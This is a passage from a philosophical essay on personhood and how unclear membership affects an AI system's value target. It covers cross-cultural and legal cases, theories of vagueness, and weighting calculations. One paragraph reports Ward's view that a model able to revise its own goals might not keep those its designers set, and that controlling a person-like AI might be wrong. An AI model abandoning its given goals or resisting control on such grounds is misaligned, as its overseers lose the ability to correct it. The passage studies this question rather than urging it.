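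*Response to Open Peer Commentaries on "Personhood and Neuroscience"* (2007) is Farah and Heberlein's reply to the fifteen commentaries published with their article. Several commentators, including Patricia Churchland, pointed out that most concepts have fuzzy boundaries. Farah and Heberlein replied that with ordinary fuzzy concepts, people at least agree on how to rank the cases. For example, they agree that a lamp is less typical furniture than a sofa but more typical than a doorknob. There is no such agreement on how to rank a fetus, an ape and a patient in a vegetative state as persons.

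Other commentators objected that a category can be real even if nobody has defined it and even if the brain projects it onto the world. Farah and Heberlein called this logically correct but silly, like insisting that two film stars might really be standing in front of the cinema screen. Their comparison isn't fair, because the person network usually responds to actual people. Farah and Heberlein also accept that evolution gave us fairly accurate perceptions of size and motion, so an innate way of perceiving things can be reliable. The lack of an agreed ranking is better evidence for their view than the brain research.

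Adina Roskies suggested that persons are real but that the innate system makes us misjudge them. James Nelson argued that the concept of a person works for clear cases even if it needs refining for hard ones. Farah and Heberlein replied to Nelson that "person" would then mean little more than "normal adult human", but that people use the word to extend moral principles beyond that group.

Some commentators thought that asking about interests would raise the same problems. Farah and Heberlein answered that people agree more about which beings are conscious than about which are persons. This is plausible for dogs and stones. But Gray and colleagues' respondents seem to have disagreed about experience in two of the disputed cases, the fetus and the vegetative patient, and language models are at least as hard to rank.

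### Conditions for AI persons

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) adapts the older criteria to machines, proposing that an AI person must be an agent with coherent goals, must understand that others have beliefs and communicate with them, and must be self-aware. Self-awareness includes knowing which facts apply to oneself, introspection, and the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them. A system lacks the first of these if, for example, it knows that certain systems should send users regular updates but doesn't realise that it is one of them.

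In early 2025, Ward found the evidence mixed. Language models sometimes did better than people on tests of understanding others' beliefs, but their scores could depend heavily on the wording of the questions. Models that researchers had trained to take risks could describe this tendency, although the training data never mentioned it. Ward knew of no test of whether a model could reflect on its own goals. If one could, its designers might be unable to rely on it to keep the goals they gave it. Ward adds that trying to control such a system might be wrong if it is a person.

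All three conditions are about abilities, so a newborn fails them, and a machine could conceivably meet them without feeling anything. Ward acknowledges that meeting them may not be enough to make something a person. The conditions are more useful for predicting how a system might behave than for deciding whether it can suffer.

### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, reject lists of criteria altogether and give Ward's work as an example of what they want to avoid. They think societies create personhood to solve practical problems, by attaching a bundle of rights and responsibilities to something that others can identify and hold accountable. For example, courts can seize a ship to pay for damage when its owners are out of reach, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious.

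Societies can also divide the bundle of rights and duties, much as someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. Suppose an AI agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there may be no human to sue. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize its money or shut down its software. The agent could be liable without having a right to vote.

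Their disagreement with Ward is smaller than they suggest, because Ward does not commit to any particular philosophical view and counts a system as an agent to the extent that it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and goals. Dividing the bundle also fits the table of cases well, since a newborn can have rights without responsibilities, and a company can have responsibilities without being able to suffer.

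An arrangement can be useful to some people and terrible for others. Slaveholders benefited from treating enslaved people as property. Leibo and colleagues regard calling something a person as an emphatic political claim, so they could say that abolitionists were demanding a better arrangement rather than reporting a fact slaveholders had missed. But whether one arrangement is better depends on whose interests count, and a machine told to choose the most useful definition of "person" would need that information first.

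## Checking personhood against other societies and legal systems

If the world determines what counts as a person, societies that developed with little contact should agree about most cases. Agreement would be only moderate evidence for this view, because all humans have similar bodies and brains and might share a concept that aliens would lack. Widespread disagreement would be stronger evidence against it.

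Ratings of minds by American volunteers can't settle whether personhood is a natural abstraction. *Weird People*, a review of behavioural research, warns that the educated Westerners who are usually studied are often outliers among humans, even in visual perception and in how they think of themselves. Anthropologists' reports cover a much wider range of people. Laws are also useful because they record what judges and legislators counted as a person when they had to decide.

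### Persons who are not human

The anthropologist A. Irving Hallowell did fieldwork among the Ojibwe of Canada's Berens River in the 1930s, according to *A. Irving Hallowell’s research on the Ojibwe animism*. Hallowell's *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View* (1960) describes a world with many "other-than-human persons", including the sun, the winds and the Thunder Birds. Ojibwe grammar puts stones in the same class as living things, so Hallowell asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long time and said that some were.

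In Hallowell's account of the Ojibwe, every person, human or not, has a lasting inner part that feels, wills, remembers and speaks. Outward shape matters much less, so what looks like a bear may be a human sorcerer. This inner part has many of the traits on Warren's and Dennett's lists. The Ojibwe and Warren could therefore largely agree about what makes something a person and still disagree about whether thunder has a memory. That disagreement is mostly about facts, so the list of Ojibwe persons is weaker evidence against a shared concept than it might seem.

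### Persons whom other people make

Other traditions seem to differ about the criteria themselves. In 1996 the anthropologists Beth Conklin and Lynn Morgan compared North Americans with the Wari' of western Brazil. North Americans tended to look for a moment, such as conception or birth, when a body permanently becomes a person. The Wari' thought other people make a person gradually, through feeding, care and shared bodily fluids. They compared a newborn to unripe fruit, said it was "still being made", and usually waited about six weeks before naming it.

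Many societies have some delay before they fully recognize a baby as a person. One explanation is that where many babies die, the delay protects parents from becoming too attached to a child who may not live. If so, the threshold for personhood would depend on the parents' circumstances as well as on what the baby is like.

In 1984, the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued more broadly that in traditional African thought, human beings become persons by taking a place in the community and meeting its obligations, and that they can fail to become persons. He pointed out that funerals for small children were brief, while those for elders were elaborate. In his account, the dead remained persons as long as their descendants remembered them by name.

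Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, replied that Menkiti had confused being a person with earning respect as one. Akan speakers may say a cruel man "is not a person", but they don't mean that others can treat him as a thing. Gyekye held that a child is already a person because it has the capacity for moral judgment, even though it can't use that capacity yet.

Gyekye's distinction removes much of the apparent conflict, because Westerners also give elders honours that they don't give to babies. But some conflict remains over whether certain infants have any standing at all. The Nankani of northern Ghana may withhold judgment about whether a newborn is human until they are sure it isn't a spirit child, and some families have killed infants they judged to be spirits.

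Marilyn Strathern's 1988 book *The Gender of the Gift* concerns where one person stops and another begins. She describes Melanesian persons as "dividuals", composed of the relationships that produced them. When a man gives away a pig that his wife raised, the pig contains her work as well as his, so it isn't simply his to give. A machine that considered only the man's preferences about the pig would overlook her part in it. But Strathern also thought that Melanesians conceive of people as individuals, and the anthropologist Edward LiPuma argued in 1998 that people everywhere have both aspects, which would mean that Melanesians and Westerners differ mainly in which one they emphasize.

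### Public doctrine and private belief

These reports may also exaggerate how differently people think. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz called the Western idea of a person as a bounded, unified whole "rather peculiar" among the world's cultures. Spiro (1993), in *Is the Western Conception of the Self "Peculiar"?*, objected that ethnographers often describe a culture's public doctrines and symbols, then assume its members think of themselves the same way.

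Spiro's best example came from his fieldwork in Burma, where the villagers he knew felt they had a lasting self and hoped it would enjoy a better rebirth, even though Buddhist doctrine denies that such a self exists. He also noted that Western thinkers such as William James and George Herbert Mead had described the self as deeply social. Contrasting Western individualism with a relational self everywhere else can therefore misdescribe both sides.

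The objection is strongest against claims that rest on proverbs, rituals or a scholar's model of gift exchange. It is weaker against Hallowell, who also reported everyday conduct. For example, during a storm an old man asked his wife whether she had heard what the thunder said, and she answered that she hadn't caught it. They seemed to be treating the thunder as a speaker rather than reciting a doctrine.

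For some purposes, though, the public doctrine matters more than private belief. A mother may regard her newborn as a full person, but if her neighbours follow a different rule, whether anyone holds a funeral or punishes someone who harms the child may depend on their rule. Anyone designing a value target to respect a community's view would have to choose between the community's rules and what its members privately think.

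### What five societies agree on about minds

Asking individuals directly avoids part of Spiro's problem. In 2021 the psychologist Kara Weisman and her co-authors published a study of 711 adults and 693 children aged six to twelve in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. According to UMass Amherst, it was part of a project led by the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann. The researchers asked simple questions about humans, animals and other things, such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. Another question, reported in Inverse's *Sunday Scaries*, was whether ghosts get hungry.

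The researchers looked for abilities that people tend to attribute or deny together, rather than assuming categories of mental life in advance. If people who think beetles get hungry also tend to think that beetles feel pain, hunger and pain probably belong to one group.

In all five countries, among both adults and children, cognitive abilities such as memory formed a separate group from bodily sensations such as hunger. People grouped social and emotional abilities much less consistently, treating them as part of the body, part of the mind or a third group, depending on the country and age group. Weisman's earlier American studies had found such a third group, which included guilt and pride, but the later results suggest that other societies don't always share it.

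This is good evidence for a common core, because the five societies differ greatly in language and religion. Other research also supports a common core. Luhrmann (2021), in *Mind*, observes that all ethnographies describe people who think, feel, imagine and hope, although societies differ about what thoughts can do and where the mind ends and the world begins. The Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children’s Minds Grow* describes a more recent study in which people in six countries believed that children develop perception early and reflection later. One of the researchers cautioned that a study of six countries can't show that the belief is universal.

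People can share a concept of mind without sharing a concept of a person. Two people can agree that a beetle gets hungry but disagree about whether it is wrong to step on it. Nelder and colleagues (2026), who studied ideas about animal minds in 33 communities, note that beliefs about what animals think and feel only partly explain why humans love, eat, torture, fear and worship them. Weisman's study is therefore better evidence that people recognise similar mental abilities than that they give moral standing to the same beings.

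### Companies, rivers, animals and embryos

A legal person is anything that can hold rights or duties in law, such as owning property or being a party to a lawsuit. Companies are the standard example of a legal person that isn't human. The law treats them as persons for reasons that don't involve their having minds. Legal personhood lets investors pool money while limiting what they can lose, and it lets people harmed by a company sue the company itself.

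New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. The local Māori tribes regard the river as an ancestor and a living whole, and had contested the government's control of it since the nineteenth century. Under the Act, the river owns the parts of its bed that the government used to own, and two guardians, one chosen by the tribes and one by the government, speak for it. The arrangement fits the Māori view, but it also let both sides end a long dispute without either owning the riverbed, so a member of Parliament could have voted for it without sharing that view.

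A court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand gave the Ganges and Yamuna legal personality a few days after New Zealand's Act. The state government appealed, partly because it didn't know who would have to compensate the victims of a flood. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months.

Courts have also disagreed about animals. In 2016 an Argentine judge ruled that a chimpanzee called Cecilia was a non-human legal person and ordered that she be moved from a zoo to a sanctuary. In 2022 New York's highest court refused to apply habeas corpus, the right to challenge unlawful detention, to an elephant called Happy. Colorado's Supreme Court ruled the same way on five elephants in 2025, however intelligent or social they were. In an earlier New York case, judges denied a chimpanzee legal personhood because it couldn't bear legal duties, although babies are legal persons and can't bear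 them either.

The legal status of embryos has varied at least as much. Tennessee's Supreme Court decided in 1992 that frozen embryos were neither persons nor property but something in between. In 2024, Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that they were children under the state's wrongful death law. Fertility clinics paused treatment for fear of lawsuits, and less than three weeks after the ruling the legislature protected them from liability without deciding whether the embryos were children.

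That response illustrates why legal personality is weak evidence of a natural category. Legislators can keep the label but remove its consequences when recognising a person causes practical trouble, and they can attach it to a river or a company when that is useful. Cecilia's case is more informative than a company's because the ruling served her interests rather than those of investors. But it was one judge's decision, and other courts have rejected similar claims.

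### US laws that deny personhood to AI

Several US states have legislated against AI personhood before any court has granted it. Idaho acted first, in 2022. Its statute, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects, but protects the status of existing companies. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists North Dakota and Utah as the next to pass such laws, in 2023 and 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code. Its House voted 93 to 2 in favor, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

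Other bills have stalled or failed:

- Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2, but it died in May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026).
- Missouri's bill to declare AI systems "nonsentient" died the same month. Ungovr attributes the failure of the state's broader AI bills to federal pressure and fears of losing broadband money.
- Ohio's House Bill 469 was still in a House committee in April 2026. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the state was unlikely to pass any AI rules by its December deadline.
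- A Kentucky representative proposed a similar law in September, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. It would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability.

These laws are far from independent, so they are weaker evidence of a broad consensus than they appear. The Regulatory Review found that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's definitions and used an identical list of eleven excluded categories. The copied bills therefore add little evidence beyond Utah's. Washington's bill was a response to a local vote that gave a river legal rights, and it put AI on a list with weather and astronomical objects.

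The reasons legislators gave also support different conclusions. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) quotes a Utah representative as saying that "a person is a person, and a tree is not." Kalantry concludes that Idaho and Utah use human genetics as the test for personhood, which lets them protect embryos and exclude AI but can't explain why companies qualify. This criticism is fair if each state has a single concept of a person, but the exemptions for companies suggest that legislators have two, one for beings who matter in themselves and another for useful legal devices.

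The sponsor of Ohio's bill against AI personhood thinks that only humans bear the image of God, and he also wants courts to blame the human who did wrong rather than "some machine that somebody hid behind", according to Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, explains that the bill would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability. It would also declare them nonsentient, but whether a system can feel doesn't depend on the law in the way that liability does.

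Liability is a serious concern even for people who have no view about machine minds. Kalantry opposes AI personhood for now because an injured person might be able to sue only an AI with no money. Claudio Zucca adds that owners could split their business among many AI entities with little capital each (abstract in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). If all of them ran on one model, a single defect could also make them cause harm at once.

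In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) consider the two kinds of personhood separately and oppose both for AI. They argue that current systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious system would lack the right kind of consciousness because frontier systems increasingly resemble swarms. Their argument about consciousness could be wrong without affecting their argument about liability. A law that denies both kinds of personhood at once is therefore weak evidence of which beings its supporters think matter for their own sake.

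The Regulatory Review proposes that such laws expire unless legislators renew them, because none of the laws it examined includes a date or a scientific review that would reopen the question. In June 2026 a court challenge to Utah's law was still pending.

### Living adults and the disputed margins

All of these traditions count ordinary living adults as persons, at least within their own community. The Ojibwe whom Hallowell studied also counted some non-humans as persons, and even on Menkiti's account, adults who meet their obligations are clearly persons. Agreement this wide would be surprising if "person" were purely a local invention.

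Recognising adults as persons hasn't guaranteed them equal standing. The original US Constitution referred to enslaved people as "persons" while allowing others to own them, and slave states punished them for crimes as responsible agents. Slaveholders could recognise that someone had a mind and still refuse to count that person's interests. Almost all societies therefore agree about who can think, speak and answer for their actions, but they agree much less about who counts for their own sake.

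Beyond living adults, the same kinds of case cause disputes again and again:

| Disputed case | Some standing as a person | Little or none |
|---|---|---|
| The unborn | Embryos under Idaho's murder law | Embryos on Warren's account |
| The newly born | Babies in North American law | Suspected spirit children among the Nankani |
| The dead | Remembered ancestors, on Menkiti's account | The dead in most modern legal systems |
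| Animals | Cecilia the chimpanzee | Elephants in New York and Colorado |
| Spirits | Thunder Birds; Hindu deities, which can own property in Indian law | Spirits in most secular legal systems |
| Places | The Whanganui River | Environmental elements in Idaho |
| Machines | None in any court so far | AI in four US states |

More knowledge would reduce some of these disputes. If the Ojibwe and their neighbours came to agree about whether thunder has a will, they would probably agree about whether it is a person. But a Wari' parent and a North American doctor could agree about everything a newborn can feel and do and still disagree about whether it is a person yet. People disagree about whether machines feel anything, and also about whether feeling would be enough to make them persons.

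## Handling borderline persons with theories of vagueness

A fertilised egg takes about 181 million seconds to grow into a five-year-old child. Many people think that the egg is not a person, and nearly everyone thinks that the child is. A single second of growth seems far too little to make the difference, but these three claims can't all be true:

1. The fertilised egg is not a person.
2. If the growing human is not a person at one moment, it is still not a person one second later.
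3. The five-year-old is a person.

If we start from the first claim and apply the second 181 million times, we must conclude that the five-year-old is not a person. Philosophers call such an argument a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap, because taking away one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty discusses a similar series in which a zygote grows in an artificial incubator. He asks whether individual strands of protein have to bind together before it becomes wrong to end its life rather than a cat's.

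The reasoning works equally well backwards. If the five-year-old is a person and one second never makes the difference, then the egg was a person too. Reasoning by small steps therefore supports neither side in the abortion debate.

Each way out of the puzzle has a drawback. Someone who thinks that personhood begins at conception can reject the first claim, but fertilisation itself takes about a day, so the puzzle returns on a smaller scale. The philosopher Peter Unger rejected the third claim in his 1979 paper "Why There Are No People", which he looks back on in *The Mental Problems of the Many*. Rejecting the second claim seems to commit us to an exact second at which the child became a person.

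### Vagueness and disagreement

Personhood is vague if people can agree on the criterion for it and on all the facts but still be unable to say whether a particular child meets that criterion. Two people who disagree about when personhood begins may instead be using different criteria. One may think that persons must be able to feel, and the other that they must be aware of themselves. A good argument about criteria could settle that dispute, and better evidence about fetal brains could settle when feeling begins.

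Dougherty's example of ordinary vagueness is Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing interest in string. People who wonder whether Cornelius is still a kitten will probably soon agree that he is a borderline case and stop arguing. Disagreements about whether embryos are persons rarely end so easily, which suggests that much of the dispute is about the criteria for personhood.

Vagueness can also arise without a gradual series. Dougherty imagines a man, Jones, who has some of the capacities that make someone morally responsible but lacks others. We may be unable to say whether Jones is responsible, even if each capacity is clearly present or clearly absent. A sharper definition would settle his case only by specifying which capacities matter, and someone would have to choose them.

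### A sharp line that nobody can find

To compare the main theories of vagueness, suppose that a robot can carry either a cat or an incubator containing a human fetus out of a burning laboratory, but not both. Its designers have told it to save a person before a cat, but a cat before a fetus that is not yet a person. The fetus is 210 days old, which we assume makes it a borderline case.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have exact boundaries that we can't know. On his view, the way everyone uses the word "person" determines the second at which a growing human becomes one. If people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary would be elsewhere. Even a correct guess about where it is could therefore easily have been wrong, so it wouldn't count as knowledge.

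On this view, the robot should treat the fetus's status like any other hidden fact. Suppose that saving a person is worth 1, saving a fetus that isn't a person is worth 0, and the fetus is equally likely to be a person or not. Saving the fetus then has an expected value of 0.5, so the robot should prefer an alternative that is certainly worth 0.8.

Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, points out that this calculation assumes the uncertainty is about facts. If the uncertainty is about moral principles, he thinks an agent shouldn't average over the possibilities. Saving the fetus would then be worth either 1 or 0, and the robot couldn't know whether that was better than 0.8. Williams is inclined to treat this kind of uncertainty as factual, but he knows of no compelling argument either way.

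Many philosophers object that unknowable moral facts can't guide action. Defenders of epistemicism can answer that probabilities guide action even when the facts are unknown, as when a hunter holds fire because a shape in the trees might be a person. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* argues that several recent objections to the theory fail. But Dougherty raises the further worry that if one second of growth can make killing impermissible, we may start to doubt that permissibility matters as much as we thought.

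### Truth on every sharpening

In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine developed a theory that doesn't require vague words to have hidden boundaries. It uses sharpenings, which are permissible ways of making a vague word exact. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither.

Suppose the permissible sharpenings of "person" put the line anywhere from day 150 to day 250. Then a fetus at day 100 is not a person, and a five-year-old is. At day 210 the fetus is a person on some sharpenings but not on others, so "this is a person" is neither true nor false. The second claim in the sorites argument is false, because every sharpening draws the line at a particular second.

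The main objection is that it seems odd for "there is a second at which the child became a person" to be true when it isn't true of any particular second. Supporters reply that the sentence means only that every sharpening puts the line at some second, which need not be the same second in each.

The robot still needs an instruction for cases in the gap. If it may do only what is truly permissible, it may save neither the fetus nor the cat. If it may do anything that isn't truly impermissible, it may save either one. Williams prefers the second rule for theories with such gaps, since advice to do neither is useless, but he thinks it permits too much. For example, if you have promised to bring a bower bird something blue, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork, the rule permits you to bring either, although the spoon is plainly the better choice.

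### Degrees of truth

A third theory lets truth come in degrees from 0 to 1. If the truth of "this is a person" rises steadily from 0 at day 150 to 1 at day 250, it is 0.6 at day 210. Each second adds only about one part in 8.6 million, so the second claim in the sorites argument is almost completely true at every step, but the tiny errors add up over the series.

This differs from a 60 per cent probability, which would mean the fetus either is or isn't a person and we don't know which. But the robot can weigh the two in much the same way, by giving more importance to saving a being the closer it is to being a person.

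Williams shows how much this matters with a bower bird that wants as many blue things as possible. Two objects that are blue to degree 0.6 are worth 1.2, more than one clearly blue object, but two at degree 0.4 are worth only 0.8. By the same arithmetic, the robot should save two of the 210-day-old fetuses rather than one five-year-old. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must either reject simple addition or give borderline persons less weight than the degree to which they are persons.

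Critics also complain that the theory replaces one sharp line with many. It implies an exact second at which "this is a person" becomes completely true, and nothing seems to make the degree 0.6 rather than 0.61. Defenders usually reply that the numbers are only a model, like the exact figures in a weather forecast. That reply is reasonable, but the robot's designers would still have to choose a number for it to use.

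### Vagueness in the world

The theories so far locate vagueness in our language, in our ignorance or in a scale of truth. A fourth possibility is that the world itself leaves some questions unsettled. By the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's test, vagueness is in the world if it would remain even for people who knew everything and spoke a perfect language. On this view, they still couldn't say whether the fetus was a person.

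According to Keil's *Introduction* (2013), Bertrand Russell, Michael Dummett, Gareth Evans and David Lewis all argued that the idea of vagueness in the world itself is unintelligible, though a growing minority of philosophers now defend it. Barnes and Williams treat unsettledness as a basic feature of reality that we can't define in simpler terms. *How Barnes and Williams have failed to present an intelligible ontic theory* (2015) objects that the possible worlds in their theory are only sets of sentences, so someone who thinks all vagueness is verbal could accept the whole theory. Barnes and Williams could answer that every theory has to take some notions as basic, but we would then need a reason to accept unsettledness as one of them.

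The instruction to the robot may be less unusual than the theory. Williams thinks the theory lets us respond to unsettled matters with ordinary uncertainty, as many people do about a future they believe is still open. The robot could then weigh probabilities without assuming that a hidden line separates persons from non-persons.

### Whether moral vagueness is only verbal

Moral realists think that moral facts don't depend on how we think or speak. Schoenfield (2016) argues in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* that if they are right and some moral questions are vague, then this vagueness is in the world and not just in our language.

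She imagines a woman called Cheryl who is agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives Cheryl surveys of how people in her community use the word "permissible". Cheryl studies the data and finds that the abortion counts as permissible on every sharpening consistent with local usage, so she stops worrying. Surveys like this could reasonably settle whether a man counts as bald, but they seem irrelevant to Cheryl's question. Williamson's theory faces the same objection, because it also makes the location of the line depend on usage.

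A realist could reply that small differences in usage don't change what "permissible" refers to. Schoenfield asks what keeps the reference fixed. If moral reality singles out one exact property, the word isn't vague. If several exact properties are equally good candidates, we would expect usage to favour some of them, so the surveys would matter again. If usage can't narrow the candidates at all, even perfect speakers would face the vagueness, so by Barnes's test it is in the world.

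Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, defends the verbal view, arguing that "wrong" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to blame people for what they did. Two communities can apply the word to slightly different acts and still mean the same thing, because they use it to guide blame in the same way. The word may be vague because several exact properties justify blame equally well, or because "blame" is itself vague. If it is unclear whether we may amputate a bystander's arm to save five lives, the act could have one exact kind of wrongness and lack another, and our practice of blaming would not settle which kind "wrong" refers to.

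Sud's reply shows that realists can avoid vagueness in the world, but they have to accept a huge number of exact moral properties that differ only minutely. Schoenfield doesn't directly defend vagueness in the world, and allows that someone who finds it incoherent could reject moral realism instead. Her argument is therefore better at showing what each position requires us to accept than at establishing one of them.

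Sud notes that "being a person" and "being conscious" plausibly raise the same problem. If a society stopped calling newborns persons, most of us would think it was wrong about newborns, not that it had given the word a new meaning. A designer who settled the robot's hard cases by surveying how people use "person" would make Cheryl's mistake.

### Deciding when there is no fact of the matter

In Williams's example, a voter said something at a party that was a borderline promise to vote for Mary, but now prefers Fred's policies. The voter remembers every word, and more evidence won't help, because the known facts don't settle whether it was a promise.

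Williams's advice is to make up your mind. Either choice is permissible, but choosing means judging that such words do or don't count as a promise, and sticking to that judgment in future. In his earlier paper, *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), Williams describes the initial choice as capricious but holds that it limits later ones. Nobody can criticise the voter for making the wrong choice without taking a side on the same unsettled question.

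This account handles the spoon and the fork better than the simple rule. You may bring either, but a conscientious person would bring the spoon because it reliably keeps the promise. The account also explains why such choices feel uncomfortable, since the voter could just as easily have judged the opposite.

*Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* objects to Williams's theory and denies that rationality has any basic requirements linking one time to another. If so, an arbitrary choice yesterday can't by itself bind us today. There are other reasons to make a robot consistent. If it decided afresh at every fire, it would save some fetuses and leave behind others exactly like them, and nobody could check its policy in advance. But a single arbitrary choice, copied into thousands of robots, would affect far more lives than one person's vote. It would be better for the people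 affected to make that choice openly than to leave it to the first robot that faces a fire.

### Whether consciousness can be borderline

If being a person depends on the capacity to feel, personhood can be vague in this respect only if consciousness can. A borderline case of consciousness would be a state in which it was neither quite true nor quite false that there was any experience. Drowsy or confused experiences are not borderline cases, since someone who has one is definitely conscious.

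Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that there are only four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line, or there are borderline cases. He thinks the first two are hard to believe and wouldn't avoid the problem. Even if every electron were conscious, we would still have to ask which combinations of electrons were conscious too.

He rejects a sharp line because most scientific theories explain consciousness by something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information. With a sharp line, a tiny difference in that sharing might make one species of toad conscious but not a nearly identical one. The sudden freezing of gradually cooled water doesn't clearly support a perfectly sharp line, because even freezing takes time and spreads through the water.

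The usual objection to borderline cases of consciousness is that nobody can imagine one, because whenever we try, we imagine some definite experience. In the blog post *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), Schwitzgebel replies that this test is unfair because it requires us to imagine the definite qualities of something that doesn't definitely have any.

Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, thinks there are no borderline cases. He compares consciousness to a light, which may be dim but is either on or off. His argument has two main premises:

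- Every borderline case has a description that would show any competent speaker why it is borderline. Someone who is five foot ten, for example, is a borderline case of "tall" in some contexts.
- We can conceive of zombies, beings physically just like us that have no experience at all.

Suppose someone describes the half-developed brain of a supposed borderline case of consciousness. If zombies are conceivable, we can also conceive of a creature with exactly that brain and no experience, so the description doesn't show that the case is borderline. A description that mentions what the creature feels doesn't show this either, because it implies that the creature is conscious. Simon concludes that no description can show that a case is borderline, and therefore that there are no borderline cases.

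Schwitzgebel's argument is stronger for anyone who thinks that consciousness depends on ordinary biological processes, few of which have perfectly sharp boundaries. Simon accepts that his conclusion would be awkward for materialists. His first premise is also open to doubt, because a case might be borderline for reasons that no description would make obvious to us. But people who can easily conceive of zombies have some reason to expect consciousness to have a sharp boundary.

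Simon notes that many people think the moral status of fetuses, fish and patients in a vegetative state depends on the answer. If he is right and feeling is enough to make something a person, there is an exact moment at which a fetus becomes one, and better neuroscience might bring us closer to finding it. If Schwitzgebel is right, there may be a period when no brain scan could show whether the fetus is a person. If personhood also requires self-awareness, it is vague on either view, because children become self-aware gradually.

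### One person or a billion

Vagueness also affects how many persons there are. Unger (1980) noted that a cloud has no exact edge, so many slightly different collections of droplets are equally good candidates for being the cloud. If one of them is a cloud, it seems they all are, and there are millions of clouds where we saw one. If none is, there is no cloud. Squires (2024) restates the argument for stones and human beings.

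Suppose 30 atoms on a woman's skin are so loosely attached that each could count as part of her or not. There are then 2³⁰ ways to draw her boundary, so more than a billion overlapping collections of atoms qualify equally well as her. A machine that gave each collection a vote would give this one woman more than a billion votes.

On the theory of sharpenings, every sharpening picks out exactly one of the collections, so it is true that there is exactly one woman, although it isn't settled which collection she is. Defenders of vagueness in the world can say that she is a single thing with an inexact boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* reports that philosophers haven't agreed whether a solution should come from metaphysics, the philosophy of language or logic.

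A machine could avoid most of the damage without solving the problem. The collections share one brain and differ by a few atoms, so whatever is good for one is good for all of them. If the machine counts each pain once, however many collections contain the brain that feels it, it gives the woman the same weight as anyone else.

The philosopher Mark Johnston raised a harder problem about "personites", stretches of a life that are like a person but begin later or end earlier than the whole life. An 80-year life divided into days contains about 427 million unbroken stretches of one day or more, only one of which is the whole life.

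Unlike the collections of atoms, these stretches can have conflicting interests. Suppose a man has painful dental treatment on Monday to prevent years of toothache. The stretch of his life that ends on Monday night suffers the pain and gets none of the benefit. If that stretch has the moral standing of a person, the dentist has sacrificed it for somebody else. Counting the pain only once doesn't answer this objection, which is about who gets the benefit.

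If only the longest stretch counts, a stretch's moral standing depends on what happens afterwards and not on anything in the stretch itself. If the man had died on Monday night, the stretch ending then would have been his whole life, and it would have counted. Johnston concludes that personites don't exist, because giving them the standing of persons would make ordinary prudence and promising nearly impossible. Someone who thinks they do exist can instead accept that a thing's moral standing depends partly on whether it belongs to a longer life.

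## Calculating how unclear membership changes the value target

A machine that serves many people has to combine their interests somehow, and the simplest way is to add them up. If x is something the machine could do, its target is

V(x) = Σ wᵢ × uᵢ(x).

The machine chooses the action x that makes V(x) = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ(x) largest. The sum runs over everyone on a list of members, where uᵢ(x) is how well member i does if the machine does x, and wᵢ is how much member i counts.

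Three parts of this formula depend on unsettled questions about persons and preferences. Who is on the list depends on whether an embryo, an elephant or a language model is a person; uᵢ depends on whether Nora really prefers £50 today or £100 in three days; and wᵢ depends on whether borderline persons count fully, partly or not at all.

### One choice under several weights

Suppose Option A gives 10 units of welfare to each of 100 clear persons. Option B gives 2 units to each of them and 1 unit to each of 10,000 borderline cases. If a clear person has a weight of 1 and a borderline case has a weight of w, then

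V(A) = 100 × 10 = 1,000

V(B) = 100 × 2 + 10,000 × w = 200 + 10,000w.

The options tie when w = 0.08. To choose between them, the machine only has to determine whether w is above or below 0.08, so someone who would give borderline cases a weight of 0.2 and someone who would give them 0.9 can agree on Option B.

| Treatment of the borderline cases | V(A) | V(B) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a 5% probability of being a person | 1,000 | 700 | A |
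| Each is a person to degree 0.3 | 1,000 | 3,200 | B |
| A sharpening on which none is a person | 1,000 | 200 | A |
| A sharpening on which all are persons | 1,000 | 10,200 | B |

The 5 per cent figure can describe two different situations. If the 10,000 cases are all alike, such as embryos of the same age, then probably either all of them are persons or none is. Option A then has a 95 per cent chance of being better than Option B by 800 units and a 5 per cent chance of being worse by 9,200. If the cases are independent, about 500 of them will be persons, and Option A is almost certainly better. The expected total for Option B is 700 in both situations.

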